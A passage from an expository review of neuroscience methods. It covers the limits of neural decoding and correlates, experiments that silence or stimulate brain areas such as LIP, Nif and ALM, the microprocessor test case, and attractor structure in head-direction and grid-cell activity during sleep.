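Decoders even had some success when the team used neurons from one session to predict wheel speed in another, sometimes with a different mouse. Those neurons couldn't have had anything to do with the movements they predicted. Mice speed up and slow down in similar ways when they turn the wheel, so activity that follows one mouse's movement partly predicts another's. The team used these mismatched sessions as a baseline and counted only decoding performance above it.

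Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. This seems too strong. The data show that more than a few systems carry signals about the choice, but a region could receive a copy of the choice without helping to make it. The team acknowledges that some of the activity may be a copy of the movement command, and cites experiments in which silencing regions linked to decisions had little effect on behaviour.

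### Movement as a confound

Meshulam and colleagues think that licking probably accounts for more of the widespread reward signal than reward itself does. Mice lick up the water they get as a reward, and during reward, activity in many regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, in step with the licking. This rhythm was missing after errors. To separate the effects of licking and reward, the team suggests giving the same water to mice that are no longer thirsty, or stimulating the dopamine system directly so that the mouse has nothing to lick.

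Mice also make movements that the task doesn't require, such as twitching their noses or shifting their paws. The team tracked the nose, paws, pupils and tongue on video, and in most regions the activity of more than half of the neurons correlated with at least one of them. Known features of the task explained only a limited part of the variation in single neurons' activity. Some of the rest may reflect uninstructed movements, which earlier recordings in mice had shown to affect activity far beyond the motor areas. According to *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila*, researchers have also found movement-related activity across the brains of worms, young zebrafish and flies.

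If a mouse always tenses its left paw just before it turns the wheel to the left, a neuron that responds to the paw will look like a neuron for choosing left. Averaging over many trials won't help, because the paw tenses on all of them. Meshulam and colleagues looked for choice signals only before the wheel moved, which rules out the feel of the wheel turning as their source, but not necessarily a change in posture beforehand. Roitman and Shadlen similarly checked their monkeys' eye movements, which were about 3% slower and shorter after strong motion, and found that this difference didn't explain the effect of motion on LIP activity.

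Researchers can film the animal and subtract whatever activity its movements predict, but this may remove too much. If a mouse leans further to one side as it becomes surer of its choice, its posture and the running total of evidence will rise together, and subtracting the activity predicted by posture will also remove much of the activity that tracks the evidence. Changing the task so that posture and evidence vary independently would be better.

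### Information the brain uses

Suppose two neurons fire at 10 and 20 spikes per second when a patch is on the left, and at 20 and 10 when it is on the right. A decoder can tell the sides apart perfectly. But if the only cell that receives their signals adds them, it gets 30 in both cases, so the rest of the brain can't use the difference.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the *decoder's dictum*, the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Researchers still reason this way. *Canonical template tracking*, a guide to decoding methods, says that above-chance decoding "informs us of the *content* of brain representations". *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes* takes a decoder's success in distinguishing two mental states to demonstrate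 "condition-specific neural coding".

Ritchie and colleagues' main example is the primary visual cortex, where neurons that respond most strongly to edges at the same angle sit together in columns. Brain scanners can't pick out these columns because they measure blood oxygen in blocks of tissue much larger than a column. Decoders can still predict from a scan which angle a person is looking at, and researchers disagree about why. Each block might contain slightly more columns for some angles than others. Or the decoder might be using a large-scale bias in how this region maps the visual field, or a response to the outer edge of the picture. So even where scientists know that a region represents angles, they don't know whether the decoder uses the same information as the brain.

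Direction of motion is a more worrying case. Decoders recover it better from scans of the primary visual cortex than from scans of the middle temporal area, even though most neurons in the middle temporal area are tuned to direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Someone using decoding to find the brain's main motion area would probably have wrongly chosen the primary visual cortex.

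Both examples depend on the coarseness of scanners, so they cast less doubt on recordings of single neurons. But the two-neuron example applies to any kind of recording.

*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) treats correlation as the first of four requirements for a representation. The activity must also affect behaviour, the behaviour it enables must fail without it, and there must be some purpose by which the activity can count as mistaken. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows larger. The activity of the neurons behind this response correlates with the growing shape, but we'd normally say that the animal represents danger, because danger is what makes fleeing worthwhile. We can't tell from correlation alone that the animal is wrong when the shape turns out to be harmless.

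The third requirement is hard to meet when one part of the brain can compensate for another. When Li and colleagues silenced one side of a mouse's motor region, the other side apparently restored the plan. If we tested each side separately, neither would qualify as representing the plan, which seems wrong. The requirement makes more sense when applied to both sides together.

LIP meets the first requirement. Its firing also had some connection to behaviour, because when the monkeys made mistakes, it matched their choice instead of the direction of the dots. But the firing would look the same if LIP only received a signal of a decision made elsewhere. Only experiments that interfere with LIP can show whether it helps make the decision.

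### What correlates are good for

Correlates remain one of the best ways to find out where in the brain to look for a mechanism. *Memory, navigation and theta rhythm in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (Buzsáki and Moser, 2013) says that theories of the hippocampus rest largely on two discoveries. One was that a patient known as H.M. had severe memory loss after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby structures. The other was a correlate, the finding that neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is. Without this second discovery, few people would have had reason to look in the hippocampus for a mechanism of navigation.

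Recordings can also rule out theories, as Shadlen and Newsome's did with the purely sensory and purely motor accounts of LIP. The claim that a region lacks a signal is easier to refute than the claim that it has one, because researchers who find no signal may have recorded too few cells or used too simple an analysis. Meshulam and colleagues warn against treating a blank on their map as proof that a signal is absent.

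A decoder can be useful even if nobody knows what the brain does with the information. Brain–machine interfaces turn recorded activity into commands for a cursor or an artificial limb, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that the designers of these interfaces pay little attention to whether the decoder resembles anything in the brain. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, two people used activity in their motor cortex to make brief and sustained movements through an interface. The activity changed rapidly as a movement began, then its rate of change fell by about 92% and stayed near its resting level while the movement continued. This pattern could help an engineer build a device that holds a movement steady, whether or not the brain uses the activity in the same way.

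## Experiments that silence or stimulate neurons

A car's speedometer closely tracks its speed, but holding the needle still won't slow the car. Firing in LIP might likewise track a monkey's choices without helping to cause them. To find out, experimenters can excite the cells with a small electric current, silence them temporarily with a drug or light, or destroy them, and see whether the monkey's choices change.

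### Stimulating LIP

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) passed a weak current through 24 sites in LIP, 12 in each of two monkeys. They put one choice target in the response field of the cells near the electrode. On a random half of the trials, they ran the current from when the dots appeared until the monkey moved its eyes.

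The current made the monkeys slightly more likely to choose the target in the response field. The effect was equivalent to having an extra 2.1% of the dots move towards that target in one monkey, and 1.0% in the other. The monkeys also chose that target faster and the other target more slowly. The current never moved the eyes by itself, and it did not change how quickly the monkeys looked at a single target when they had nothing to decide, so it probably affected the decision and not just the movement.

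The reaction times also give a clue to what the cells contribute. Extra firing could add to the evidence at each moment, as stronger motion would, or to the running total. To see the difference in the coin-tossing model, suppose that the dots move at random and the bound is 6.

| Effect of the current | Choices of the target | Steps to choose the target | Steps to choose the other target |
|---|---|---|---|
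| None | 50% | 36 | 36 |
| The total starts at 1 instead of 0 | 58% | 32 | 40 |
| Each step favours the target 51.4% of the time | 58% | 36 | 36 |

A head start and a little extra evidence can bias choices equally, but only the head start makes one choice much faster than the other. When Hanks and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to one monkey's data, the effect of stimulating LIP resembled a head start of about 17% of the distance to the bound. The effect of stimulating the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, resembled an extra 9.3% of the dots moving together. This is what you'd expect if MT supplies the evidence and LIP holds the total. However, as Katz, Yates and colleagues pointed out in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), a current can also activate cells in connected areas, and one of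 those areas might hold the total instead.

### Silencing LIP

Katz and colleagues recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area. LIP firing followed the monkeys' choices more closely than MT firing did. Given two trials with identical motion, one with a left choice and one with a right choice, someone guessing which was which from a single cell's firing would be right 54% of the time with an average MT cell and 70% with an average LIP cell. Part of this difference may come from timing, because the team measured LIP firing shortly before the eyes moved and MT firing while the dots were on the screen.

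The team silenced the cells by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Electrodes next to the injection showed that the cells stopped firing, and the team estimated that the drug spread about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion fell by 68.5%. They did well again when the team moved the display to a part of the visual field that other MT cells cover. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, a drop that could easily have been due to chance, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either target.

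The drug did affect behaviour in another task. Two targets flashed briefly, and the monkey could later look at either location. Each side of the brain mainly deals with the opposite side of the visual field, and with one LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side about 9% less often. To check whether the other LIP had taken over in the motion task, Katz and colleagues put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP deals with, and still found no clear effect. They concluded that LIP's signals aren't critical for these decisions and may come from other areas or develop through long training. They noted a similar result in rats from *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (Erlich, Brunton and colleagues, 2015). Silencing a parietal area whose activity tracks accumulating evidence did not affect the rats' decisions.

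In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that other cells had compensated for the loss. They mapped where the relevant cells were in LIP, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the team used a virus to give the cells an artificial receptor that inhibits them when another drug activates it.

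In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear early bias, they initially chose correctly on only about 60% of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other one was. The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. The three monkeys that received muscimol also started later sessions with a weaker bias.

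The larger volume of silenced tissue seems a better explanation for the different results than a bias that lasted only for the first hundred trials. Averaging over a typical session of about 400 trials in Katz and colleagues' experiment would have diluted such a bias, but they had looked for changes within sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier display may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time.

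Alternatively, LIP may matter more for judging what is on the screen than for planning the response. UChicago News reported experiments in which silencing LIP impaired monkeys' decisions about visual patterns, and said the 2016 experiments had tested only LIP's role in planning movements. Katz and colleagues had themselves suggested placing the moving display, instead of a target, in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells cover.

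Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an area can contribute to a decision even if the brain can manage without it. For example, *Methods matter*, a review of these techniques, reports that an animal has only temporary trouble moving its eyes after permanently losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure), but lasting trouble after losing both.

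The two LIP experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since silencing LIP biased monkeys against choosing the opposite side in both. They disagree about whether this also happens when a monkey judges evidence. Even if it does, that bias wouldn't show that LIP adds up evidence, because an area that only directed attention could produce it too. Silencing had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the other LIP was still working and represents the evidence for both choices, so they would expect a bias. That is reasonable, but it also means silencing one side can't easily show whether LIP adds up evidence or only directs attention.

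### When a large effect misleads

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) investigated why suddenly silencing a brain area called Nif ruins a zebra finch's song, although the song recovers after permanent damage to Nif. Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to control the song's timing. After the team silenced Nif on both sides of the brain by injecting muscimol, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and sounded like the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. Injections slightly above Nif had no effect.

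Five birds sang much as before when they started again two days after the team destroyed Nif on both sides. They hadn't practised in the meantime, so they can't have relearned the song. Yet from the previous experiment alone, you would probably conclude that Nif helps to produce it.

To see what happened in those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's activity fell sharply and some songs were badly degraded. HVC's activity and the songs both recovered over the next few days. A possible explanation comes from the team's simulation of HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, with some help from Nif. Without that help, many neurons don't quite reach the level at which they fire, so the chain slows down or stops early. If each neuron then becomes easier to set off, the chain works again.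 The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before they recovered.

Temporarily silencing the motor cortex and permanently losing part of it also had different effects in rats. Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. A small injection of muscimol into the motor cortex disrupted both the timing and the paw movements. One of these rats later lost that part of its motor cortex permanently, and ten days afterwards it performed the skill as well as before.

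Otchy and colleagues call a brain area "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity but gets no essential information from it. They call an area "instructive" if it supplies information or a computation that isn't available elsewhere. The songbird brain area Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but is probably instructive when a young bird learns the song by listening.

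Permanent damage can mislead too. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. Within ten days the finches' songs no longer resembled the originals, but they later recovered. HVC is essential for the song, so the recovery probably doesn't mean that its inhibitory neurons normally do nothing.

Silencing LIP had an early effect that faded, as silencing Nif did in the finches. Jeurissen and colleagues think that other areas took over some of LIP's work. But silencing LIP might instead have briefly disrupted areas that make the decision without it, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC.

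Two of Jeurissen and colleagues' findings support their explanation. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still tended to ignore a treat on the affected side, so they had recovered only in the task they had been practising. The bias was also weaker in later sessions, although LIP had presumably worked normally in between, which suggests that the monkeys had learned something. One could test this further by letting a monkey rest for an hour after the injection. If the bias was gone when it started the task, practice couldn't be the reason.

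### Perturbations that separate hypotheses

Experiments like these are more informative when rival hypotheses predict different results. For example, in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016), Li, Daie and colleagues silenced one or both sides of a motor region called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) while a mouse waited to move. The table shows what four hypotheses predict. Hu and colleagues don't list the last one in their account of the experiment.

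| Hypothesis | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side holds the plan without help from the other | That side doesn't recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side holds the plan and can restore it to the other | That side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| The two sides can hold the plan only together | Neither side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Another area holds the plan and sends it to both | That side recovers | Both sides recover |

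The activity recovered only if one side had kept working, as predicted in the second row. Showing that the sides help each other required silencing just one of them, and ruling out another area as the source of the recovery required silencing both as well. Another area might still take part, but it can't keep the plan while the whole ALM is silent.

Chen, Kang and colleagues then recorded both sides at once in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021). Their mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right to report it. After the team briefly silenced one side, the mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials, compared with 83.9% normally. But the effect differed greatly between mice. In some, each side kept its signal while the other was silent, and the plan recovered well. In others, silencing the left side also abolished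 the signal on the right, and the plan didn't recover. In these mice, silencing the right side had little effect on the left.

The pole had been on the right of these mice, so their left hemisphere received more of the touch signal. When Chen and colleagues trained another group with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to lead instead. So training can change the arrangement that Li and colleagues found.

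The same reasoning applies to connections between different areas. A brief disturbance to one area should soon disappear if several areas can each keep track of a choice, but should have a lasting effect if that area controls the others. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports that briefly silencing one side of the superior colliculus in mice caused a lasting shift in the choice signals in ALM.

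Perturbations can also test a hypothesis about what a brain area does. In the accumulation model, something has to detect when the total reaches the bound. If the superior colliculus does this, silencing one side of it should act like raising the bound for one of the two choices, making that choice slower and less common. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tested this in monkeys and estimated from the animals' choices and reaction times that silencing one side raised the bound for that choice by 31.9%. This is better evidence for a specific role than a general drop in performance would be, although it depends on the model being roughly right.

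It also helps to record from neurons while silencing them. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* describes mice whose ALM activity tracks the time until they lick. Silencing ALM for 0.6 seconds delayed the lick by an average of 0.47 seconds. Silencing an area that only triggered the lick could also delay it, so the researchers recorded from ALM during the silencing. They concluded that the silencing had paused the timer.

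### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody knows in advance how a monkey decides or a finch sings, so it is hard to tell whether a method has given the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. Jonas and Kording ran three games on a simulation of the chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as its behaviours.

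A computer science student could explain roughly how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits, including an adder made of simple parts like Shai's half adder. The chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

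They began by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so none of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use. If only Donkey Kong had to carry a one while starting up, for example, a transistor that helps with carrying would seem specific to that game, even though another program might need it just as much.

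Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning in the transistors. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a preferred level. But none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of the game produced different pictures and also used different parts of the chip.

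Other methods gave partly correct results. An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another, they correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the part that holds results. But in the game Pitfall, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

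Finally, they tried dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of many units as combinations of a few signals. They reduced the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders to six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the six matched the chip's clock, which keeps its operations in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

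The chip couldn't work without these signals. But the clock ticks in the same way whatever the chip is calculating, so finding it doesn't show that the chip follows instructions or explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording could also recognise the signals only because they had a list to check them against, which a neuroscientist who found six signals in a brain would not have.

One objection is that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are noisy, whereas the chip does exactly the same thing every time. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains do much more in parallel. Brains also evolved rather than being designed, have more redundancy, and may have more specialised areas.

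Jonas and Kording accept these differences and agree that researchers should be cautious about generalising from the chip. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and they can run any experiment on it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

Jonas and Kording's answer is convincing for tuning. If a transistor can be strongly tuned to brightness without having anything directly to do with it, a neuron can be too, and tuning alone can't show what either one does. The lesion results are harder to apply to brains. Nearly half of the transistors were essential for every game, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without harm, and experimenters usually silence thousands at once. Disabling the whole adder would have been a closer comparison.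 Jonas and Kording reply that removing larger pieces might show roughly where functions are, but would still fall well short of understanding the chip.

They also blame the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many of the chip's abilities together, so it is hard to tell from a failure which one a transistor supports. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A theory would have helped even more, because someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could control the inputs to a small circuit and check whether its outputs were the correct sum and carry.

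## Neural activity in sleep, imagination and the absence of a stimulus

A sleeping mouse keeps its head still and sees almost nothing, so its neural activity can't simply follow what it sees or how its head turns. If that activity keeps the structure it had during waking, something inside the brain must maintain that structure. Sleep is about the closest anyone can get to testing Shai's dark-room argument in a mouse.

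### A compass that works in sleep

Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains that each cell has its own preferred direction and that together they cover the full circle. When the animal turns, different cells become active. Signals from the inner ear track the turn, and landmarks keep the system aligned with the surroundings.

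Theorists proposed in the 1990s that these cells form a *ring attractor*. In this model, cells with similar preferred directions excite each other and suppress the rest, so only one group is active at a time. The network has a stable pattern of activity for each direction and returns to one of these patterns after a small disturbance. Turning the head moves the activity from one pattern to the next. Such a network should keep its cells coordinated during sleep, whereas cells that each responded separately to input from the eyes and ears should become uncoordinated.

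Adrien Peyrache and colleagues tested this in 2015 by recording head-direction cells in seven mice, first as the mice looked for food and then as they slept. The cells were in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, deep in the brain, and in the postsubiculum, a part of the cortex connected to it. In waking mice, two cells tended to fire together if their preferred directions were less than 60 degrees apart, and at different times if they were further apart. This was also true in both REM and slow-wave sleep. The direction the cells signalled changed about as fast in REM sleep as in waking, and about ten times faster in slow-wave sleep.

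Peyrache and colleagues used each cell's preferred direction during waking to decode a direction from the activity of sleeping mice. Such a decoder will produce a direction from almost any activity, so it can't show by itself that activity during sleep forms a ring. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues looked for the ring in the same recordings without using any directions.

Four made-up cells show how this can work. Each prefers a different compass point, and the numbers are spikes per second:

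| Head points | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| North-east | 17 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| East | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| South-east | 3 | 17 | 17 | 3 |

If you continue the table round to north-west, cross out the first column and shuffle the rows, each row will still resemble two others more than it resembles the rest. North-east, for instance, is closest to north and east. Linking every row to its two closest matches gives a closed loop of eight, and a row's position along the loop corresponds to the angle of the head. You can't tell which row is north or which way round is clockwise, because that information was in the column you crossed out.

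Each moment in a real recording can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each cell. To find the shape the points make, Chaudhuri and colleagues in effect drew a ball around every point and let the balls grow. The balls soon merge, sometimes leaving a hole that disappears as they grow further. Small holes that close quickly are probably due to noise, but a large hole that lasts suggests that the points lie on a ring. The team then fitted a curve to the ring and measured positions along it.

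In waking mice, position on the ring closely matched head direction once the team had chosen a starting point and a direction of travel around the ring. In one recording, position on the ring accounted for about 94% of the variation that the cells shared, compared with about 75% for measured head direction. The comparison may somewhat favour the ring, because the team calculated position on it from the same cells' activity. But a mouse can also misjudge which way it is facing, or anticipate a turn, and its cells should then follow its own estimate instead of the direction the camera recorded.

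The ring was almost identical in REM sleep. When the activity strayed from the ring, it tended to move back, as it would in an attractor. Some of this return could be measurement noise, because a cell that happens to fire unusually often at one moment will probably fire closer to its average at the next. An experiment that pushed the activity off the ring and found that it returned would be more convincing.

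In REM sleep, the activity's position on the ring drifted at random, 20 to 50 times faster than a model predicted from noise in the individual cells. Chaudhuri and colleagues think the cells were receiving a signal that moved it, as the signal from a turning head does in waking. The sleeping circuit therefore probably had an input, though not from the outside world. The recordings can't show whether the ring arises in the thalamus or in other areas that send signals to the thalamus.

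Other analyses gave consistent results for waking and REM sleep. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* applied a different label-free method to the same recordings and also found one connected shape with one hole. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* used separate recordings from the postsubiculum and found that cells in awake animals had the same tuning to position on the ring as to the real direction of the head.

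Chaudhuri and colleagues found that in non-REM sleep, which includes slow-wave sleep, the points form a cone instead of a ring, with the waking ring around its rim. The angle around the cone still corresponds to a direction, while the distance from the tip depends on how much the cells are firing overall. A model of the same attractor circuit produced a similar cone when its overall input rose and fell. So the circuit may be much the same in non-REM sleep as in waking, even though its activity has a different shape.

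Decoders trained on waking activity had missed part of this because they treated every state as a point on the ring, and the decoded direction seemed to jump quickly and at random. On the cone, the team could see periods of slow drift alternating with smooth sweeps about eight times as fast as waking movements. *Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples* also found that the direction signal in non-REM sleep was closely timed to ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus.

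### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

This makes the activity of a module repeat. Suppose the spacing is 50 centimetres. When the rat walks 50 centimetres along one of the pattern's axes, every cell returns to the same point in its pattern, so the module's activity is the same at 20, 70 and 120 centimetres. The activity therefore goes round a loop, and it goes round another loop when the rat walks along a second axis. Gluing two opposite edges of a sheet of paper together makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes the surface of a doughnut, or *torus*.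 In theory, the activity of a grid module should lie on a torus even though the floor is flat.

Finding a torus takes many more cells than finding a ring. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules with between 66 and 189 grid cells each. They again used the method of growing balls, but a torus has more features to look for than a ring. Like a bicycle's inner tube, it is a single piece with two different loops, one round the wheel and one round the tube, and a hollow space inside. All six modules had these features while the rats explored an open box. As the balls grew, the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with the cells' spike times shifted at random.

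The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the triangular patterns. The torus remained, and most cells fired at nearly the same place on it as before. In five of the six modules, the cells' firing in the open box depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's position in the box.

Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either state, possibly because it had only 72 suitable cells. Another showed no torus in slow-wave sleep until the team analysed only the 69 cells that tended to fire in bursts. This evidence is weaker because the team reanalysed a subset after the first analysis failed, but it had sorted the cells by the timing of their spikes in waking, so it didn't choose them because their activity formed a torus.

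A torus could also arise without an attractor, if grid cells got their patterns from inputs such as the place cells of the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in particular places. But relations between place cells change from one environment to another and in sleep, so relations between grid cells should have changed too. They didn't, which suggests that connections among the grid cells maintain the torus. Khona and Fiete (2021) had already argued in a review, *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, that scientists could rigorously claim that the brain builds attractors and uses them to compute. The recordings in sleep are good evidence that the brain builds them, but weaker evidence of how it uses them, since a sleeping rat isn't navigating.

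### What the activity means in sleep

Chaudhuri and colleagues found the ring in sleep without labels, but they could identify it as a ring of directions only because the same cells had signalled direction while the mice were awake. Many other variables are circular, including the time of day and the phase of a step, so someone who recorded only sleeping mice would find a ring but have little idea what it represented.

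The problem is greater when the label determines what the researchers look for. In waking rats, the positions signalled by grid cells repeatedly sweep outwards from the animal, alternating between left and right. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* reports the same sweeps in sleep, but its decoder used each cell's tuning from an earlier waking session. The regular alternation is hard to explain as an artefact of decoding, but the claim that the sleeping brain sweeps across places still assumes that each cell represents the same positions in sleep as in waking.

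Eye movements give some support to that assumption. *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* recorded between 30 and 72 head-direction cells in each of six mice. When a waking mouse turns its head left, its eyes usually jump left too. In REM sleep, the head stayed still, but the direction and size of the eye movements matched changes in the direction the cells signalled. This match would be strange if the activity no longer had anything to do with direction. However, the eye movements also complicate the evidence, because the brain activity in REM sleep could be following them.

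Head-direction cells can also lose their link to the outside world while an animal is awake. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) rotated rats in ways that disoriented them, and the cells kept firing but stopped signalling particular directions. A researcher who checked only for a match with the real direction might conclude that the head-direction system had stopped working. A label-free analysis of many cells would be needed to find out whether the ring was still there and had only lost its alignment with the room.

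### Journeys the animal doesn't make

Sleep removes the task as well as the stimulus. In other experiments, researchers have studied awake animals that had something to remember or plan.

In 2008, Eva Pastalkova, Buzsáki and colleagues reported on rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze. Between choices, each rat ran in a wheel for several seconds, so its location and surroundings didn't change. Its hippocampal cells still fired one after another in a reliable order. The order depended on whether the rat was about to go left or right, and it predicted the rat's choice even when that choice was wrong.

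Running alone can't have produced these sequences. If the cells had simply been measuring how far the rats had run, the sequences should also have appeared when rats ran in the wheel without having to remember anything, but the team didn't find them then. The sequences come closer to explaining a thought than a single active cell does, since they include a series of states in a particular order. It is unclear what the intermediate states contribute, because a different cell might be active at each moment simply because the brain is keeping time until the choice.

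In 2024, Sujaya Neupane, Fiete and Mehrdad Jazayeri gave monkeys a task in which the intermediate states should matter. The monkeys learned the order of a row of pictures and used a joystick to travel from one picture to another. They then had to do this without seeing the pictures in between, holding the joystick long enough to cover the distance. They also did this with pairs of pictures they hadn't practised, so they must have learned something about the whole row.

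During these hidden journeys, the activity of some cells in the entorhinal cortex rose and fell in time with the spacing of the pictures. The team's attractor model predicted that recalling each hidden picture would briefly slow the journey and correct some of the accumulated error. Both the monkeys' behaviour and the variability of their cells' firing fitted this prediction. The monkeys might only have been counting regular beats, but nothing obvious would make an ordinary timer correct itself where the pictures would have been.

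In 2023, Chongxi Lai and colleagues instead rewarded rats for producing hippocampal activity itself. The rats first ran around a virtual arena while the team trained a computer program to match their hippocampal activity to places. The team then disconnected the rats' movements from the display. In one task, the rat moved through the virtual arena to a goal by producing the activity for places along the way. In another, it stayed in one place in the arena and moved an object to the goal the same way. The rats did well at both tasks and could sustain the activity for a distant place for several seconds.

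So a rat can produce the activity for a place without being there. But it could see the results on the display, which may have helped it correct itself, so the experiment didn't remove the stimulus entirely. The computer also turned the activity into movement towards a place, so the experiment can't show that the rest of the rat's brain uses the activity in that way.

### Seeing and imagining

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and researchers can record single neurons while the electrodes are in place. In 2000, Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried recorded neurons in the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby areas while patients looked at pictures and then imagined them with their eyes closed. Some neurons were selective during imagining, meaning they fired differently depending on which picture the person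 imagined. Of the neurons that were selective during both seeing and imagining, 88% had the same selectivity in both.

In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, Wadia and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons use the same code when people imagine objects as when they see them. They recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects. They used an artificial network to describe each picture's visual features as a list of numbers. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used an *axis code*, in which the response depends on a weighted sum of these features.

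With only two features, for example, a neuron might weight the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. An object with the values 2 and 1 scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 2. An object with the values −1 and 2 scores only 1, so the neuron responds to it less. An object with the values −2 and 4 also scores 2, so the neuron's response doesn't distinguish it from the first object. A second neuron with different weights can respond differently to these two objects, and with enough neurons you can work out an object's features from their responses.

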